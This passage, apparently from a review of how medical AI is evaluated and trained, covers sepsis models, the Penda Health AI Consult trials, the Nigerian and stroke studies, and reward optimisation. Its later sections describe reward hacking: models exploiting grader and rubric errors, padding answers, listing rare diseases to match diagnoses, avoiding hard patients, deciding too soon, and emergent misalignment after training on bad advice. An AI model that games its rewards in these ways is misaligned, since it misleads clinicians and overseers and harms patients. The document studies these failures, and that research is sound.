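The AI Clinician generally advised less fluid and more vasopressor, but a randomised trial of a similar approach found no clear survival benefit. In ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock received either restricted fluids and early vasopressors, or more fluid and later vasopressors. The typical patient in both groups spent 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the early-vasopressor group and 14.4% of the fluids group had died, a difference that could easily be chance. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors, at 0.6% against 5.0%.

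The trial compared two fixed strategies in emergency departments, whereas the AI Clinician adjusts doses for each patient in intensive care. Its recommendations might still be right about which patients need more or less fluid. But the idea that physicians generally give too much fluid and too little vasopressor no longer offers much support for those recommendations. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, says that treatment policies of this kind still need prospective evaluation before hospitals use them.

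A model's good average can also hide poor advice for some patients. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a newer sepsis model on the records of 6,928 patients. Using importance weighting, they estimated that it did 2.97 points better than physicians overall, but 2.98 points worse for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, whose physicians most needed help. That deficit could be chance, but the model did significantly worse, relative to physicians, on these patients than on the rest.

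They then gave six difficult written cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of five experts rate the possible treatments. Unaided physicians chose an optimal treatment, as judged by the panel, 47.1% of the time. Always following the model's recommendations would have achieved 31.8%, but physicians who saw them reached 56.3% because they often improved on poor advice. The difference between the two groups of physicians wasn't statistically significant. The standard here was also expert opinion, so the experiment can't show whether patients would have lived longer, but it does show that a policy's score on old records can be a poor guide to what happens once physicians use it.

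Researchers still rely on the old measure. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, had a language model write reward functions for three intensive care treatments, partly because the usual hand-written ones are arbitrary. They acknowledge that nobody can verify such a reward without trying it on patients, but still report importance-weighted scores 60% to 77% above the physicians'. Their rewards use stable bodily measurements as a stand-in for survival, which is the kind of reasoning that failed in CAST. Long-term survival is the right goal, but they do have an argument against rewarding 90-day survival, which is a noisy signal for a decision about the next four hours. If a patient dies of an unrelated cause 60 days after leaving intensive care, a model penalised for that death could learn that stabilising and discharging people is a mistake.

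### Trials and their substitutes

Randomisation deals even with confounding that no record could reveal, but ARISE FLUIDS took 51 hospitals and four years to compare two strategies, and it was still too small to rule out a meaningful difference in deaths. Trials on that scale can't supply a reward for each of 25 actions in 750 states. They can test a policy that researchers have already learned from records, or test the AI's advice itself, as a trial in Kenya has done.

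A cheaper option is to imitate a trial with existing records, as Kaul and Khurshid suggest for testing models. This *emulated trial* prevents some mistakes. For example, a patient who dies in the second hour can't receive a drug that physicians usually start in the fifth. A careless analysis counts that death as a result of not giving the drug, which makes the drug look better. An emulated trial starts follow-up at the same point for every patient and compares strategies from then on.

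The RCT-DUPLICATE project (Wang and colleagues, 2023) used insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials. The correlation between the emulated and real results was 0.82 overall and 0.93 for the 16 trials that the data allowed the team to imitate closely. These correlations are high enough to make emulation useful for training. But copying a trial's rules doesn't reveal how sick patients were if nobody recorded it, so emulation will probably do worse in septic shock, where physicians react from hour to hour to how a patient looks.

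Developers can also keep a model close to normal practice. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used conservative Q-learning to train a model to choose steroid doses. This method lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. Xu and colleagues used a related method that avoids actions physicians rarely took. Both methods make a model less likely to favor a treatment just because a handful of patients who received it happened to survive.

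A cautious model can't find a better treatment that physicians hardly ever use. If nearly every hospital gives too much of a drug, few records show what a smaller dose would do, so the model trained on those patients' outcomes will repeat the physicians' error and keep recommending the usual dose.

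## Do answers that experts rate higher make patients healthier?

Recorded outcomes have many faults, so a developer might train on expert ratings instead and assume that better-rated answers also make patients healthier. To test that assumption, researchers have to measure both expert ratings and patients' health for the same tool, which they rarely do. The best evidence comes from AI Consult. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, built this tool to check its clinicians' work.

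Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As the officer fills in the record, AI Consult sends the text to a language model, which checks it for gaps and mistakes and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they don't have to follow the advice. Penda uses a general-purpose model and gives it instructions, examples and a summary of Kenyan guidelines. Studies of AI Consult can show whether ratings and health improve together, but they don't test a model trained on either.

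### Fewer errors on paper

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, read the records of 5,666 visits and scored them from 1 to 5, with a 1 or 2 counting as an error. In the main part of the study, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool and treatment errors were 13% less common.

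The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Physicians who rated the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one, so it doesn't explain the result. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

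Penda also phoned patients about a week after the visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of the patients gave no answer.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool again between April and July 2025, this time with patients' health as the main outcome. In this cluster-randomised trial, they randomised the 103 clinical officers rather than the 9,691 patients, so everyone who saw a given officer was in the same group.

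The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem, from an inappropriate prescription to death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know who had used the tool, decided which of the reported events counted, so even this outcome includes some expert opinion.

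The same panel rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for the completeness of the note. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

Both studies used GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024. The trial used a version from May 2025. By late 2026 the model is more than two years old and several generations behind, so the trial is a poor guide to how much a current model could help. It is more useful for judging whether higher expert ratings mean healthier patients, because experts rated the work done with this old model clearly higher. Penda had chosen GPT-4o for its speed, since advice is hard to use after the officer has explained the plan to the patient, so a stronger but slower model might not have done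 better.

### Was the failure rate higher or lower?

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures for the same trial.

The difference comes from the adjustment. The raw odds of failure (the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one) were 8% higher with the tool. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (an odds ratio of 0.77).

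An adjustment can reverse the direction because the clinics were split very unevenly. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where most officers have the tool, the tool will look bad for reasons unrelated to its advice. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

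| Clinic | Patients with the tool | Failures | Patients without it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 400 | 16 (4%) |
| Healthier patients | 400 | 3 (0.75%) | 1,000 | 10 (1%) |
| **Both** | **1,400** | **33 (2.4%)** | **1,400** | **26 (1.9%)** |

The tool prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic, yet total failures are higher with it. Severity of illness distorted the comparison in the same way in the earlier example of the infection drug. Randomisation normally prevents this distortion, but randomising 103 officers does so less reliably than randomising 9,691 patients would.

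The adjusted figure is the better estimate and was the main analysis, not one added later, but it is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with a tool that prevents a quarter of failures, has no effect or does slight harm. The interval narrowly excludes a halving of failures, the effect Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect. Their separate estimate of the absolute difference runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so by that measure a halving is just possible. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so these aren't 14 independent confirmations.

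### How many patients would settle it?

Suppose the tool really lowers the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is close to the trial's best estimate. The usual formula for the size of a trial is

patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the conventional 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The sum in brackets is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so each group needs about 10,800 patients. The table compares this with other differences the researchers might look for:

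| Difference to detect | Patients per group, before allowing for clusters |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors, as rated from notes: 56.6% to 49.4% | 750 |
| Treatment failures: 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 |
| Treatment failures: 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| Treatment failures: 2.0% to 1.74% (13% fewer, like the rated errors) | 43,000 |

Patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information than if their results were unrelated. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients they needed by 1.5, and they expected to lose touch with 10% of patients. With the same allowances, a trial would need about 36,000 patients to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%. Their trial analysed 9,347, which gave it roughly a one in three chance of detecting that fall.

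Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still. There were 14 with the tool and 17 without it. According to NPR, Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, thinks it would take about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

This is a serious obstacle to using outcomes as a reward in primary care. In about 98 of 100 visits, a model would get the same reward almost regardless of its advice, and the few failures would often be unrelated to that advice. Expert ratings can reveal a difference with about one-fourteenth as many patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the same dilemma in trials, where researchers must choose between measures that clearly reflect what the model did and measures that matter more, such as deaths. But a rating is a kind of surrogate endpoint, and CAST showed how badly those can mislead, so the smaller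 sample is useful only if the errors that experts mark are ones that harm patients.

Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so it could reach 36,000 patients in about five weeks if everyone took part and answered the phone. Follow-up is harder. Penda's routine calls got outcome data for fewer than 40% of patients, whereas the trial's research assistants lost touch with only about 1%. A developer could use outcomes on this scale to choose between two versions of a tool, but could hardly use them to score each piece of advice.

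### Why did the ratings improve more clearly than the outcomes?

One explanation is that the experts were rating the notes rather than the care, since they saw only what officers wrote. AI Consult prompted officers to write more. By the end of the first study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. In the trial, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, and a copied treatment plan would read well even if the patient never received the treatment.

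The trial's checks on particular decisions partly support this explanation. Among feverish patients, 76% got antibiotics with the tool and 79% without, and the tool didn't clearly improve the use of malaria drugs or the care of malnourished children either. Some of these groups were small, though, and at least one behaviour did change, with spending on antibiotics falling by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

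The first study gives another reason to be cautious about ratings. Treatment errors appeared to fall by 19% to 22% when language models graded the records, compared with 13% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians with AI Consult had been revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria, so other language models could be expected to grade those notes favorably.

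A second explanation is that most patients were going to recover anyway. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's account. The first study also supports it, because physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet only 4.3% of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better. Most of those errors can't have done much harm within a week.

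This also limits what the tool could have achieved. If every treatment failure resulted from an error, and the errors the tool prevented were as harmful as the rest, failures would fall by 13%, just as errors did. A trial would then need the 43,000 patients per group in the table's last row. It would need even more patients if some failures had other causes, which is nearly certain.

Officers also often failed to follow the advice in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the panel thought their decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. In the first study, Penda had coached officers and shown them how they ranked against their colleagues, which halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert.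 The trial added no such incentives.

Some officers in the trial's control group may also have learned from the tool already. The trial began in the same company four days after the first study ended, and Korom and colleagues had found that officers who used AI Consult gradually made fewer of the mistakes that set off its alerts. But such learning, like ignored advice, should shrink the difference in ratings as well as the difference in health, so neither explains why only the ratings clearly improved, unless officers put advice in their notes without acting on it.

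The trial followed patients for only two weeks, so it would have missed the strokes that treating high blood pressure prevents years later. But the tool could prevent more of these strokes only if it got more people treated. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults and started treatment for 23 of them, compared with 5.5% and 36 for officers without it. These differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to expect that the trial missed a benefit for blood pressure. A longer follow-up might still have found benefits for other conditions.

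The trial was certainly too small to detect a modest effect. Agweyu and colleagues say that failures were rarer than they had expected, but they had planned for a 2% failure rate without the tool, and the trial found that rate. Their unrealistic assumption was that the tool would halve it. Mild illness and the trial's small size are together enough to explain the unclear result, even if the experts' ratings were sound. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the ratings, though it doesn't support them either.

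### Reviewers who had met the patient

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested the paperwork explanation more directly at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then independently examined and treated the patient, and afterwards compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which. The study shows whether a reviewer who has met the patient agrees with one who has only read the notes, but not whether the advice improved anyone's health, because no patient received treatment based on it.

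The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, but that share fell by only 0.9 percentage points after the revisions, a drop that could be due to chance.

Physicians from a university and a teaching hospital also reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients, and they liked the revised plans much better:

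| Reviewers of the same 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's comments |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians, from the records | 63% | −16 points |
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | −4 points (could be chance) |

Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because the clinic's physicians had judged the original plan very harmful or had seen a large difference between the two versions, so the percentages don't apply to patients in general. The contrast between the reviewers is still informative. The academics had the other physician's notes, the test results and the health worker's plans, so if they lacked any information, nobody had written it down.

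Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure. The model often recommended acting on it, even though its instructions listed it as a low priority at these clinics. The academics valued this advice more than the clinic's physicians did. They had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. The physicians may have known that a patient who had come about something else was unlikely to keep taking the tablets. The study can't show which group was right.

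Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on either group's judgment. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The model's comments led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia, nearly all of which were negative. Health workers didn't detect significantly more illness, and the share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these conditions hardly changed. On this evidence, the physicians who had examined the patients were closer to the truth, at least about these three conditions.

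### A stroke trial in which patients did better

The clearest benefit to patients comes from a different sort of system. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial that randomised 77 Chinese hospitals treating 21,603 people with a stroke caused by a blocked artery. About half the hospitals used software that combined AI image analysis with support for hospital treatment and for preventing further strokes.

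*GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (American Heart Association, 2024), an early summary of the trial's results, reports that hospitals with the software scored 91.4% for quality of care and the others 89.7%. Over three months, 2.9% of patients at the hospitals with the software had a new stroke or similar event, compared with 3.9% at the others. The risk was 26% lower, with a plausible range of 6% to 41%.

A gain of less than two points in the quality score came with a substantial benefit to patients, while in Kenya a large gain in ratings came with no clear benefit. The size of an improvement in process is evidently a poor guide to the size of the improvement in health. Stroke patients face a high risk of another stroke within months, and some of the treatments that prevent it are backed by strong trial evidence, so a small change in care can matter a great deal. The trial was also large enough, and bad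 outcomes common enough, to detect the difference. But the hospitals knew which group they were in, and the AI was only part of a package of measures, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the AI.

These studies are too few and too different to give a general rule. GOLDEN BRIDGE II shows that a process measure and patients' health can improve together, although its quality score was not a panel's opinion of written answers. None of the three African studies shows that patients became healthier when a language model gave help that experts rated highly. The Nigerian study gives a reason for doubt, because it shows that reviewers who only read the notes can see a large improvement where physicians who have met the patients see almost none.

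A more direct test would be to check whether the individual patients whose care was rated higher had better outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the ratings and patient outcomes for their 2,000 visits, which would let other researchers do this. But at a failure rate of 2%, only about 40 of those patients would have had a treatment failure, so the result may be imprecise.

Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients whom physicians judged to have been given inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate medicines. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied when they get one, even if they don't need it. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could therefore learn to prescribe unnecessary drugs, so the physicians' ratings would be the better guide in this case.

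## What goes wrong when a model is optimised hard or meets new patients?

A flawed measure, such as how many of Penda's patients go elsewhere for care, does limited harm when managers use it only to compare clinics. It becomes a more serious problem when a developer trains a model on it, because training rewards answers the measure overrates as well as good ones. The model may also have to advise patients unlike those it learned from.

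### Picking the highest score

An answer's score is its true quality plus an error. Suppose a grader correctly gives 5 points out of 10 to 80% of a model's answers and 8 points to another 19%. The remaining 1% deserve only 2 points but contain something that makes the grader give them 10. The table shows what happens if a program generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

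| Answers to choose from | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average true quality | Chance that it is an overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 7.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2.0 | nearly 100% |

Picking the answer the grader scores highest helps when there are ten to choose from, but with 100 it gives worse results than picking at random, even though the grader is right 99% of the time and its scores keep rising.

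Some errors do less damage than this. If errors and true quality are unrelated and follow bell curves of the same width, half of the chosen answer's lead in score over the average answer reflects better quality, however many answers there are. The dangerous errors are large, rare ones that favour bad answers, and a developer who checks a few dozen answers will probably miss them.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it repeatedly makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by letting one reward model stand in for human judgement and training others on its labels. Optimising too hard against the trained reward models eventually lowered the true score. The gain in true quality from reinforcement learning roughly followed the formula

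gain = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants and d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For any positive α and β, the gain peaks and then falls to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits direct preference optimisation. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem.

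Adding more comparisons helps only slowly, so a medical developer can't easily solve the problem that way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and fitted the best achievable gain to the square root of the logarithm of that number. That 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the square root by only 40%.

### Easy ways to score

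When a model is trained to match physicians' preferences, the easiest improvements are often in how an answer reads. Clinicians on MedArena tended to choose answers with more bold text, which a model can add without learning any medicine. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* compared which words three training methods rewarded in chest X-ray reports. Direct preference optimisation gave the most reward to the medical words in only 14% of correct reports, and to the other words in 36%.

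Their own method did so for the medical words in 59% of reports. It builds each pair by changing only the decisive phrase, such as "left lung" to "right lung", so the two answers have the same style. It also uses altered images to discourage lucky guesses. It scored about five points higher than direct preference optimisation on average across the tests.

A model rewarded for agreeing with guidelines can learn to give answers that are hard to fault. "Discuss an anticoagulant with your physician" fits the English, American and European advice for the 70-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, but it gives her little help in deciding. Rewarding a model for naming the recorded diagnosis has a similar weakness. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every case or gave descriptions broad enough to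 match many diseases. To catch this, the researchers compared each answer with the related but wrong diagnoses listed in the original case, and penalised it as too vague if it also matched most of them.

A model trained to improve patient outcomes can raise its average by avoiding difficult patients. Suppose that 90 of 100 patients have a 95% chance of recovery and the other ten have a 50% chance. If the model advises all of them, the expected recovery rate is 90.5%. If it refers the ten difficult patients elsewhere, the rate among those it advises rises to 95%, though no one is healthier as a result. The remedy is to count every patient who arrives, including those the model refers elsewhere.

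Combining rewards can also help. *How reinforcement learning can help medical AI systems reason like a doctor* (2026), published by the developers' university, MBZUAI, describes the training of MediX-R1, a model that interprets medical images. The developers said the model exploited a single reward but began to learn when they combined a language model's verdict with a measure of similarity to the reference answer. This works only if the two rewards are wrong about different answers, and an answer that repeats an error in the reference would satisfy both.

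### Deciding too soon

A model can learn a shortcut even when the reward contains no error. Murphy and Saenz could show this because they invented the patients and could therefore calculate the best way to handle them.

They simulated three tasks: deciding whether to renew a prescription, deciding how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain, and choosing a dose when both clots and bleeding are a danger. The model starts with an incomplete case. It can ask about up to 18 findings, each either present or absent, and then has to choose an action. Its reward is

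value of the action for the patient's hidden condition − 0.03 × number of questions

so an action worth 0.90 earns 0.81 after three questions. The researchers trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on this reward alone. They then trained it with an added bonus for informative questions:

bonus = λ × (uncertainty before the answer − uncertainty after it)

Uncertainty here is entropy, the sum of −p × ln p over the possible conditions, where p is the probability of each. If two conditions are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If the answer to a question makes one 90% likely, the entropy falls to 0.33. With λ at 0.2, that question earns a bonus of 0.07, more than the 0.03 deducted for asking it. The bonus applied only in training, and every model took the same test without it.

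The results for chest and abdominal pain come from 60 new cases. A case counts as solved if the reward was within 0.03 of the best possible policy's. The two middle rows are averages of three training runs, and each of the other rows comes from one model.

| Training | Average reward | Reward in the two dangerous cases | Moderate cases solved at least once in 12 attempts | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
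| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Final action only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Final action plus bonus | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Questions and action trained separately | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Training on the final action alone raised the average reward but made the model commit to an action too early. The best policy asks about 3.9 questions per case. For one patient with abdominal pain who needed emergency treatment, it asks four questions and gets a reward of 0.83. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to hospital, for a reward of 0.17.

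Rare cases carry little weight in an average. Dropping one question from all 60 cases saves 1.80 points. If the question matters only to the two dangerous cases, it has to improve the reward in each by 0.90 to be worth asking everyone. But asking so few questions didn't maximise the reward. The best policy under the same reward asks twice as many. The model learned an easy improvement but not a better one that required asking the right questions in the right order.

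The bonus helped, most clearly in the 35 moderate cases. The evidence about dangerous cases is very weak, because there were only two. The untrained model could solve one of them. All three runs with the bonus could still solve it, but one of the three runs without the bonus could not. When the questions and the action were trained separately, the model solved both dangerous cases for a while, but the researchers had picked that version using the test cases, and the advantage disappeared with more training.

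The bonus also needs tuning for each task. In the dosing task, the best policy uses about 2.8 questions. The model averaged 1.4 with no bonus, 2.7 with λ at 0.1 and 4.1 with λ at 0.2. Even at 0.1, its average reward was slightly lower than before training, because questions add little value in that task.

In the prescription task, the bonus didn't prevent the damage. After imitating careful examples, the model asked an average of 2.8 questions and earned a reward of 0.195 in the seven high-risk cases. Rewarding the final action then raised its average reward from 0.318 to 0.431. But it now asked an average of only 1.3 questions and earned 0.032 in the high-risk cases, less than the untrained model's 0.151. With the bonus, it earned 0.043 in those cases.

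Murphy and Saenz also tested whether rewards could make up for a gap in the examples. When they removed every high-risk patient from the pain examples, the model never chose emergency treatment, so there was nothing for a reward to reinforce. When they kept 30% of those patients, the model solved every high-risk case at least once in 12 attempts, but its typical attempt was poor. Further training with the bonus improved the typical attempt but reduced the share of cases it solved at least once from 100% to 14%.

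These experiments used one small model, and most of the comparisons come from a single training run. The simulated patients never gave ambiguous answers, and no clinical experts had validated the values assigned to the actions. The study is good evidence that a model can learn a bad procedure even when the reward for its final action is correct, but it can't show how often this would happen with a larger model or real patients.

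### When the grader is wrong

Real medical rewards contain errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model increasingly exploits these errors during training. The researchers trained a small language model on 12,519 medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking its answers against rubrics. A panel of three much stronger models then checked the same answers. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel on 17% of the criteria.

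Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as satisfied. At first, the three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of these. By the end they rejected 65%, so most of the new credit was undeserved. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

Some of the mistakes were simple, such as accepting an answer that gave only the risk of stroke or only the risk of bleeding when the criterion required both. The grader also credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the required one. The better grader made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

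However, a better grader can't fix a poor rubric. The panel preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the points in the rubrics were for including something, and few were for avoiding errors.

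*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. After a small model was trained with an ordinary rubric, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria about whether the answer suited the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that question, including one that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

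The researchers traced this to the reward by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Length was a symptom, since a version trained to write answers 42% shorter scored 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, hardly better than before. Grouping the same criteria, and awarding a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9. The researchers' full method reached 36.8, still well below the untrained model.

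Language models did the grading in both studies, so physicians might disagree with some of these results. But the results are a reason for caution about gains like ClinAlign's on HealthBench, because a model can score higher there while getting worse in ways the criteria don't measure. They also make it seem less likely that CLR-voyance-8B's long answers reflect thoroughness.

Physicians' rubrics have weaknesses that a model could exploit. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined criteria in HealthBench Professional that give full points for doing "at least one of" several things. In 52 of 219 such cases, an answer had done exactly one. Splitting these criteria into separate items lowered scores on the affected conversations by up to 15.9 points but did not change the ranking of six models.

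A flaw that hardly matters for ranking finished models may matter much more in training, where a model can learn to do only the easiest item on every list. Sometimes one item is enough, but only a clinician can tell when. Automatic checks can't yet replace that judgement. When five language models were used to find badly written criteria, their agreement on some types of flaw was only slightly better than chance.

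### From one hospital to another

A model can fail when its surroundings change, even if nothing it learned was false. A widely used sepsis alert from the records company Epic Systems is a well-documented example. In its fact sheet, Epic reported an accuracy of 76% to 83%, which is roughly how often the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without. In 2021, researchers in Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, leaving out alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. It scored 63%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

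Part of the gap came from what Epic counted as sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, objected that Epic's analysis defined sepsis by billing codes alone, but didn't think the analysis was wrong. A billing code can show that a hospital charged for treating sepsis, but not when the patient became ill. The alert also did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results from 47% to 83% in outside tests, where 50% is chance.

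That version used the same formula at every hospital. In 2022, Epic released a second version that learns from each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an accuracy of 82% to 92%. That is probably a real improvement, although such results depend heavily on how researchers define sepsis and which alerts they count. Performance still varied a lot between institutions, and many alerts were false.

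A model can rank patients equally well at two hospitals and still give more useful alerts at one than at the other. Suppose it flags 80% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those without it. If 5% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, 22% of the alerts will be correct. If only 1% have it, 5% will be correct, and staff may start ignoring the alerts.

Another problem for models trained on treatment outcomes is that the effect of advice depends on what else a hospital does. For example, patients with asthma had a low pneumonia risk only where they went straight to intensive care. Retraining on local records partly fixes this, but small hospitals may have too few cases, and the new model will learn any confounding in those records. Records also become outdated as treatments and testing habits change.

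Guidelines are easier to adapt to a new place, because a developer can, for example, replace the American threshold for anticoagulants with the English one. But the developer can't tell from the text whether a recommendation works in a clinic that lacks the drug or the laboratory. MedGuideX also made smaller gains on benchmarks its developers hadn't used to select the model, which shows that what a model learns from guidelines transfers only partly.

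Physicians' preferences depend on where they work, and a reward model doesn't show this. For example, the two groups of physicians in the Nigerian study disagreed about high blood pressure. A reward model trained on one group's choices would apply that group's priorities everywhere, and nobody could look up which of them were out of date.

Learning from rewards may still transfer better than imitation. In *Med-RLVR* (2025), a small model rewarded for correct exam answers scored about the same as one trained on examples when the questions were of a familiar kind, and 8 percentage points higher when they were unfamiliar. But moving a model to a new set of exam questions is a much smaller change than moving it to a new hospital.

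### Bad medical advice and misbehaviour elsewhere

The effects of medical training can also spread beyond medicine. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was trained to write insecure code and then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. The paper calls this *emergent misalignment*.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with medical advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 health questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and trained copies of the model on each kind. They then asked these models 44 other questions, such as how to make money quickly, and counted answers that were malicious or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Such answers were common only in the models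 trained on wrong answers. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, such as never to see a doctor.

Rewards can have this effect too. When the researchers trained another model, o3-mini, with graders that rewarded inaccurate advice in several fields, it also began to misbehave more widely. In a further test, training GPT-4o on health answers of which 25% were subtly wrong was enough to cause some misbehaviour. The effect still appeared in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), where a model trained on bad medical advice misbehaved in 26.8% of 1,344 answers on other subjects.

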